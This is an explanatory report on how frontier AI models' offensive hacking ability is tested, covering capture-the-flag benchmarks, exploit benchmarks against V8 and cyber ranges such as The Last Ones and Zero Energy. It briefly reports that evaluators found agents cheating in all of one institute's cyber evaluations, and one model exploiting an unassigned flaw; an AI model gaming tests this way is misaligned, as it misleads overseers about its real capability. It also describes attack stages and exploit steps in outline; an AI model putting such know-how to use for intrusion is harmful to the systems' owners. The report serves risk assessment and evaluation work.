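# Measuring AI Capability in Offensive Cybersecurity, and How Threat Levels Are Misjudged

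## What is being measured when an AI's hacking ability is tested?

Offensive cybersecurity means breaking into computer systems by exploiting their weaknesses. Criminals and spies do it to steal or cause damage, while hired testers do it with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix what they find. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. They read program code, point out flaws and write programs that exploit them, and the best models break into hardened test networks without human help. The companies that build the models, government institutes and specialist firms therefore test this ability, and the results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what restrictions.

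A test of an AI's hacking ability usually produces a number, such as the share of exercises the model solved or how many of ten attempts reached the end of a simulated attack. That number measures the model's performance on those tasks, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of danger. Estimating danger from it takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

### Flaws, exploits and agents

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An office building has a similar flaw if the latch on a side door does not catch when the door swings shut slowly, or if the caretaker has set a sound lock to stay open until midnight. An intruder who knows about the bad latch still needs a way to use it, such as waiting for someone to leave and catching the door before it settles. In computing, an *exploit* is the code or procedure that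 turns a vulnerability into access or damage. If the latch's maker does not know about the fault, it has no repair to offer, and every building with the same latch is open to whoever has noticed. Security researchers call such a flaw a *zero-day* because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

Finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it are separate skills, and a model may be good at the first and poor at the second. Some tests stop once the model has identified the flaw. Others also test whether it can build the exploit. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines an autonomous attack as one in which the model gets from analyzing a vulnerability to a working exploit by its own reasoning and planning.

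A language model by itself only produces text. An evaluator turns it into an *agent* by running it in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, the program runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This program, together with the tools, memory and instructions it supplies, is the *scaffold*.

The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its *token budget*, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write in one attempt. The budget stands for time and money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so an attempt that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $120. At the prices of the version released five months earlier, the same attempt would have cost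 $150. As prices fall, an attacker with a fixed sum can afford longer attempts, even if the model gets no better.

A score measures a model with a particular scaffold and budget, not the model alone. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a private firm that tests models for hacking ability, describes a steep rise in performance during 2025 on the firm's hardest exercises. It attributes the rise partly to better reasoning and training data and partly to changes in the scaffolding and tools.

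### The stages of an attack

One exploit is rarely enough to break into an organization. Security specialists divide an attack into stages and often call the sequence the kill chain, a term from the military.

An attack starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which machines can be reached from outside, what software they run and who works at the target organization. Then comes first access, a foothold on one machine, often an unimportant one. The foothold usually carries only the rights of an ordinary user, so the attacker next looks for a way to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The attacker then moves through the network to other machines, often repeating the earlier stages on each. The last stage is carrying out the goal, which may be copying files, altering records or shutting down a service.

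The chain matters for measurement because the chances of success at each step multiply. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step attack only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it will complete the attack about 82% of the time. This calculation is crude because it treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each, while a real agent can back up, try again or find a shorter route. But it explains why a model can do well on single steps and still fail at whole attacks, and why a modest gain in reliability on each step can look like a sudden leap.

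Evaluators have built tests for individual hacking skills and for attacks that take many steps. A *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. It mostly tests one or two skills. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines that the agent must work through step by step.

In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at individual commands but poor at holding a plan over thousands of interactions, remembering the layout of the network and changing approach when one was blocked. The firm judged that models could not yet carry out fully autonomous intrusions, but it was wary of assuming this limit would last. Within months, models had overcome it on test networks.

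### Capability, deployed behavior, uplift and risk

*Capability* is what a model can do at its best, and trying to bring out that best performance is called *elicitation*. Evaluators give the agent a good scaffold and an ample budget. Where possible, they also have the developer turn off the *safeguards*, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit misuse of a deployed model. Refusals would tell evaluators about the safeguards, but not whether the model could do the task.

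A model's behavior as deployed, with its safeguards on, can be very different from its capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for everyone, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place when a query falls under certain topics. Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas and was first made available to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A capability test would give the same result for both, but a test of what customers get would give different results. Deployed behavior is also less stable than capability, because a developer can tighten a filter within hours and a user may get around it just as quickly. The distinction matters less for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because whoever runs it can try to remove the safeguards.

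*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. For a given person and a given task it can be written as a difference:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of breaking into some system from 2% to 30%, and an expert's from 90% to 95%. The same model gives the beginner an uplift of 28 percentage points and the expert an uplift of 5, though the expert may gain in other ways, such as finishing in a tenth of the time. Uplift also depends on what attackers are assumed to have without the model, since most already have search engines, existing hacking tools and older models.

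Published work does not always keep capability and uplift apart. Liu and colleagues distinguish two routes to harm: uplift, where the AI works alongside a human attacker, and autonomy, where it carries out the attack from reconnaissance to final objective. To quantify uplift they use CTF tasks. Yet the agents in those tests work by themselves in a sandbox, and no human attacker takes part. What the tests measure is capability on the separate skills that an attack requires. Liu and colleagues do call the tasks a proxy, which is fair, but the step from "the model can do this" to "people will do better with it" remains an inference. Measuring uplift directly would mean giving people a task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how they do. Standards for such work are still in the making: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards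 agency, invites comments on a first public draft until February 22, 2027. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the US government's new term for advanced AI.)

*Risk* is about the harm that results, and it depends on a great deal besides the model. A rough way to write it, for one kind of attack, is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

and the risk that a model adds is the difference between this figure in a world with the model and in a world without it. None of the three terms comes straight out of a capability test. They depend on who wants to attack, how well the targets defend themselves and what an intruder could do once inside. To fill them in, analysts need a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might attack what, by which steps, with what chance of success and what harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies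 write detailed scenarios naming the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, and that they look for the bottlenecks where AI would make a real difference. Without such an account, a developer has little basis for turning a score into a risk rating.

A model can score very high on a hacking test and still pose little risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's testing body, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, which is the highest possible score. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6.2 Astra on one locked machine for a handful of trusted staff, the score would be the same, but outside attackers could do almost no harm with the model. The actual risk is higher than that, but lower than one might infer from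 the score alone. The institute ran its tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, and it cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that, unlike at a defended company, no security team was watching the range, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

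### Two ways to misjudge the threat

If an assessment underestimates the threat from a model, the developer may release it with too little protection, and if it overestimates the threat, people may restrict or fear a model that would have done little harm. Either error can happen because the evaluator measured capability badly, or because they measured it well but drew the wrong conclusion about risk.

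Current tests can underestimate or overestimate an AI's hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the usual caps on computing effort changes measured capability, which suggests that tests with those caps may underestimate it. It also reports that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can lead to overestimates, because an agent that reaches the flag by a shortcut may earn the points without having the skill the task was meant to test.

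Success on a hacking test is stronger evidence than failure. If an agent completes an attack without cheating, it can do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the scaffold may have been poorly designed, or the budget too small. This makes it hard to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out what such an argument would need. The developer starts with risk models, which are accounts of how harm could come about, and derives proxy tasks that stand in for the real ones. It then defines the settings in which to test the model on those tasks, and only then brings in the results. A low score would be weak evidence of safety if no risk model called for the task or if the setting held the model back.

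Overestimating the threat can do real harm because hacking ability is dual-use. Defenders find the flaws they need to repair with the same skill that intruders use to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic warned that Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, and in the same announcement it described how such models had helped defenders secure critical software.

### Who runs the tests

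Developers test their own models first. They have the fullest access, since they can test unreleased versions and turn safeguards off, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. Most of the safety frameworks published by leading developers set out a systematic process for identifying extreme cyber risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

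The AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the main outside evaluator in Britain. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, in building its recent cyber ranges. It also tests safeguards.

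Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published model assessments carry the name CAISI. The center is part of NIST and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, including those in cybersecurity. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's tasks, which is not part of AISI's brief.

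The center tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments by then. It needs no agreement to test open-weight models, and has assessed several from China, including Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with AISI.

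Private evaluators such as Irregular and research laboratories like the one in Shanghai make up the rest of the field. Irregular keeps the design of its exercises secret. Models train on much of the internet, so a public exercise and its solution may end up in the training data, and a model could then score well from memory. Secrecy guards against this, but it also means outsiders must largely rely on the firm's account of how hard the exercises are.

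## What do tests on single hacking tasks show?

The simplest way to test an agent's hacking ability is to give it one target and one goal and have a program check whether it succeeded. Evaluators have built many *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of such tasks used to compare models. They differ mainly in how much help the agent gets and how closely the target resembles software people rely on. Some consist of puzzles from hacking competitions, while others use current phones and databases in which nobody has planted a flaw. The best models have solved every puzzle they tried from one well-known competition set, and more than a third of the challenges in a large test on real products.

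### Capture-the-flag tasks

Hacking competitions existed long before language models, and their puzzles come with a scoring method. A program can instantly compare the flag an agent submits with the correct one, so evaluators can run thousands of attempts without a human judge.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that asks for a one-time password. The username and ordinary password are in the files that come with the task, and a programming mistake lets an intruder skip the one-time password. The agent scores 1 if it submits the flag and 0 if it doesn't. *Cybench* also splits each task into intermediate questions, so an agent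 that finds the flaw but can't exploit it gets partial credit.

Cybench rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without intermediate questions to guide them, the models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less. These are the times of the fastest teams, so a typical professional would need longer.

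NYU CTF is a larger set of 200 university-level challenges. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models on all of them, and Claude 4.5 Opus did best, solving 59%. Agents solved 9.5 percentage points more of the challenges on Kali Linux, which comes with over a hundred hacking tools, than on ordinary Ubuntu.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An agent may use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the lower two levels and 50 million at the upper two. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded 73% of the time.

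Live contests from 2025 show roughly how models compared with people before that jump. Anthropic entered Claude in a competition for teams from technology companies, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place among about 180 teams. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th. Claude quickly solved the challenges it could and then got stuck, so a one-hour test would have ranked it far higher than the two-day test did. At the qualifier for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests, it solved nothing.

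A solved CTF task shows that the agent can use a particular skill on a target designed to be breakable. Unlike an intruder facing a real system, the agent knows from the start that there is a flaw to find and that it leads to a flag.

### Known flaws in real software

To make tests more realistic, evaluators began using flaws that researchers had already reported in real software. The unrepaired versions usually remain available, so an evaluator can set one up and let an agent attack it.

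*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of known flaws. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but has to find it in the "zero-day" setting, even though the flaw is already publicly known. A pass means the agent successfully attacked a real application, but one with a serious flaw that its makers have since had the chance to fix.

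CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a general description of a weakness, and must write an input that triggers it. The main check is whether the program crashes, which a computer can detect automatically. Finding the right input can be hard because the agent may have to trace how data flows through a large project to work out what will reach the faulty line. But causing a crash doesn't give an attacker access to the system.

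### From a flaw to a full exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets after the crash. It uses 41 flaws reported since 2024 in V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 is hard to attack because Google protects it with several layers of defense, which Lee and Brumley left on. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The agent received a short description of each flaw and the programmers' fix, but no example of an attack. An attacker is in the same position when a fix has been released but many users have not yet installed it.

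They divided the way to a full exploit into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the fault
- gaining limited control over the engine's memory
- getting past the sandbox, the barrier that confines the engine, to memory outside it
- taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

A program checks every step. It runs the agent's input on both the unrepaired and repaired versions of the software and compares the results to see whether the agent has triggered the right fault. It also hides a random number in memory the agent should not be able to read and checks whether the agent's code returns it. Each submission runs three times with different random numbers and must pass all three, so an agent cannot pass with a value that happened to work once. An exploit that works two times in three gets no credit, even though it might still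 be useful to a criminal.

Lee and Brumley tested nine models, giving each three attempts per flaw and up to 300 rounds of reasoning and action per attempt. Nearly all the models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw. None of the eight publicly available models built a full exploit in the main experiment, though GPT-5.5 built one when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview built 18. A benchmark that only tested whether models could trigger the fault would have shown a much smaller difference between GPT-5.5, which did so for 27 flaws, and Mythos Preview, which did so for 37.

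*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is a broader set of 898 tasks. It covers 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must use it to gain unauthorized control, which it proves by fetching a flag. With standard defenses off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Turning the defenses on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero.

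In ExploitGym, an agent must obtain the flag by using the intended flaw, and a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to judge whether it did. Lee and Brumley avoid AI judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate, but a purely mechanical check can miss the use of a different flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a case. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, then recalled a different flaw in the same version of V8, exploited it and gained full control. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such a solution. The success is some evidence of danger, since an attacker would not care which flaw worked, but it is poor evidence that the model can build an exploit from an unfamiliar flaw.

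GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if any of them ended in running the attacker's code, so Astra produced at least one full exploit in each of the 41 tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, but that includes partial credit for intermediate steps, so it isn't the share of flaws the model exploited.

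Because the model might have read about the old flaws in training, OpenAI built a fresh version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Memory may not account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the fresh version also includes attacks on complete releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not permit a full exploit. The scoring probably differs as well. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score can't be the share of flaws exploited at least once. It is presumably an average over attempts, which is a stricter measure than the best of five. During this test the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

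### Real products with no planted flaw

In all of these benchmarks, the agent can count on a flaw existing. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test, released in June 2026, that gives the agent no such guarantee for most of its targets. Each challenge combines a real system, such as a current phone or a database server, with a fixed goal and starting point. For example, the agent might have to read a phone's messages, starting from an ordinary app without special permissions. Irregular plants no flaw and gives no hint about where to look. It hides a flag that the agent can reach only by achieving the goal, so a program can confirm success even if the agent took a route no one had foreseen.

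Failure is harder to interpret, because an unsolved challenge may be very difficult or impossible. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty of each challenge in advance, using factors such as how closely experts have examined the code and how strong its defenses are. It also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with an unusual name. A browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are on the phone, so if an agent working through the browser mentions the name in its reasoning, the agent has very likely found a flaw.

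In the first published result, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%. The rate is low, but each success meant breaking into a product in current use. In one case the agent searched the public record of changes to a program and found a fix made 55 minutes before the test began. It determined that the installed version still had the flaw, and it had a working exploit five hours after the fix was made. Users got the fixed version four days later.

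Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 10% in the earlier report, on a different set of challenges. Irregular advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, because products and public knowledge of their flaws change.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
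|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The Easy to Hard labels are predictions, and they are at best a rough guide to what models find difficult. The percentages do not fall steadily from Easy to Hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

The products also differ in how well defended they are. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in one challenge, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave GPT-6 Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a widely used browser, without contributing any ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had an exploit for a build that lacked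 some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular had tested the model on other targets and without internet access, so the findings are compatible, but a reader who saw only Irregular's would have underestimated the model.

### One success in several tries

The same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually run several attempts, and the score then depends on what they count. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

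chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves each task in 30% of attempts (p = 0.3) and the evaluator counts the best of three (k = 3), the model will score about 66%, since 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. With nine attempts it would score about 96%.

Real tasks do not follow the formula this neatly. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on privately written programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If the model had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It probably solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts do little for the second group.

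Counting successes in different ways can reverse a ranking. Irregular has a set of 22 "atomic" challenges, each testing a single skill. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once in its original assessment, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20. But in Irregular's later comparison, GPT-6 Astra had the higher average success rate in all three areas tested: 100% against 94% in simulated network attacks, 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% against 51% in avoiding detection.

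Small numbers of attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Its observed rate is 30%, but a weaker or a stronger model could easily have produced the same result. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. With observed rate r, number of runs n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For r = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or roughly 11% to 60%. With three tries, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 94%. A model with 5 successes in 10 has an interval of 24% to 76%, so ten runs each are too few to tell which model is better. If the seven Elite challenges in FrontierCyber are a fair sample of such targets, a model that solves none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 35%.

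Many attackers need only one success. They can develop an exploit on their own copy of the software, where nobody notices the failures, and then use it against every machine that has the same flaw. Developing the exploit can also be cheap. An attempt by Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 full exploits. That is well below Google's reward of $10,000. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that criminals who want to profit from many victims can tolerate a high failure rate as long as attempts are cheap.

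The argument is weaker once the attacker is inside someone else's network. A failed attempt there may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then close the hole or throw the intruder out. Because the attacker may not get a second try, the average success rate is often the better guide.

### Worn-out tests

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Several hacking benchmarks are saturated or close to it.

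| Benchmark | Early result | Latest result found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | only tasks that the first human team solved within 11 minutes (2024) | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| NYU CTF | 22% (as listed in February 2026) | 59%, Claude 4.5 Opus |
| AISI expert-level tasks | none (before April 2025) | 73%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CVE-Bench | up to 13% | 93%, GPT-5.5 |
| CyberGym | 29% (as listed in February 2026) | 83%, Claude Mythos Preview |
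| ExploitBench | 18 of 41 full exploits, Claude Mythos Preview | 41 of 41, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | 17%, Claude Mythos Preview | 42%, GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierCyber | 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 38%, GPT-6 Astra |

The two results in each row often come from tests run under different conditions. The Cybench score, which appears in *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, covers only 35 of the 40 tasks, with success counted on a single attempt. The latest CVE-Bench score comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko. The figures from February 2026 are in a table by Zhuo and colleagues. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that CyberGym's original paper used a sample of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran all 1,507. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks and no time limit, while Wang and colleagues had allowed two hours per task. The improvement is too large to be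 explained by these differences, but they make the exact size of each jump unreliable.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success on OpenAI's internal CTF tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both these tasks and CVE-Bench as saturated. AI reached a perfect score on the replacement, ExploitBench, less than four months after it was published. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company had judged the public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

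Saturation can hide a large difference between models. In the spring of 2026, people often compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits until ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Evaluators can still use a saturated benchmark to compare smaller models or to check that a new version has not lost a skill.

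Evaluators have replaced tests that are no longer informative with tests that use newer flaws, such as OpenAI's updated version of ExploitBench, or harder targets, such as OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all but one involve flaws unknown to the software's makers. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Evaluators can also measure effort, which can distinguish two models that both solve every task and bears directly on what an attack would cost. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts while writing about a quarter as much text as its predecessor, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much.

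Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes scenarios that go beyond single tasks and require the agent to chain many together. When Irregular introduced these scenarios, no model it had tested could solve any of them.

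## Can a model carry out a whole attack on a network?

An intruder with access to one machine has to work out where that machine sits in the network, what it can reach, and whether anything stored on it, such as a password, gives access to another. Each step may be easy for someone with the right skills, but there are many steps, much of what the intruder finds doesn't help, and a password found in the first hour may not become useful until the tenth.

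Single-task tests remove most of this difficulty, because the evaluator picks the target and the agent starts each task afresh. A model can therefore do very well on these tests and still fail at a whole attack. On Irregular's atomic challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI has built. Zero Energy is probably also better defended than the targets in those challenges, so the need to chain steps may explain only part of the gap.

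### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a network of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same physical hardware. Its designers fill it with the servers, office computers, user accounts, and internal barriers that an intruder would find in a company. The barriers stop a machine in one part of the network from reaching machines in another. AISI first adapted public CTF tasks and later switched to building its own ranges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), it switched because the CTF tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid.

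In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers also planted a series of weaknesses leading from the starting point to the goal. This guaranteed that each range had a solution. It also let the designers divide the attack into steps and count how many the agent completed.

At the start of a run, the agent gets a goal, a machine to work from and a token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its spring 2026 tests. That is 40 times what it allows for its easier CTF tasks, and as much text as several hundred long novels.

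The simplest score is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal, known as full solves. When no model can finish, this score is zero for all of them, so evaluators have to rely on the average number of steps completed. Once a model finishes every time, they can measure how many tokens, how many hours or how much money each solve takes.

Step counts can make a model look closer to the goal than it is. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of its first two ranges, describes a run that completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The expert would therefore average about 16 minutes on each step the model completed and 48 minutes on each of the ten it didn't.

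### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The 32-step range is The Last Ones, a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated in its study that a human would need 14 hours to complete it, but gave a figure of 20 hours in later posts. These estimates give only a rough idea of the range's difficulty.

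| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o, from August 2024, barely got started on the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, got about a third of the way with the same number of tokens and halfway with ten times as many. Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. According to the AI Security Institute, it finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

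The seven failed attempts averaged nearly 18 steps each, since all ten attempts together completed about 220 steps and the three full solves account for 96 of them. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step, a full-solve rate of 30% would imply that failed runs averaged only about 12 steps. The model therefore seems to have had more trouble with the later steps, as one would expect if those steps also take people longest.

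AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the improvement was real, and the 95% intervals of 31% to 83% for the newer checkpoint and 11% to 60% for the older one overlap heavily. However, the newer checkpoint also finished a second range that the older one had not. AISI concludes that later iterations of a model can change AISI's estimates even when the developer has not released a new model.

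GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. This is surprising, because Mythos Preview had been far better at developing exploits on ExploitBench. An agent attacking a weakly defended network probably doesn't need exploits as difficult as those for Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it matters more that it keeps track of what it has found and keeps going. With so few attempts, though, the models could still differ considerably at this task despite the equal scores.

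The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to finish it. In AISI's study, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete it. AISI points out that this is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT. The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

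Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks when given access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and set out to build ranges to test this.

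### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a way through such a network when nobody has planted one.

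Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each is an Active Directory forest, a group of accounts and machines under its own administration, so an intruder who controls one section doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. Traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

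The agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, with a connection to the network but no username or password for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and it had to prove it had done so by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no hints about how to reach this goal.

Two models solved the task, so it was possible even though it had no planted route. Some FrontierCyber challenges may be impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol must have failed for another reason, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

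| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short.

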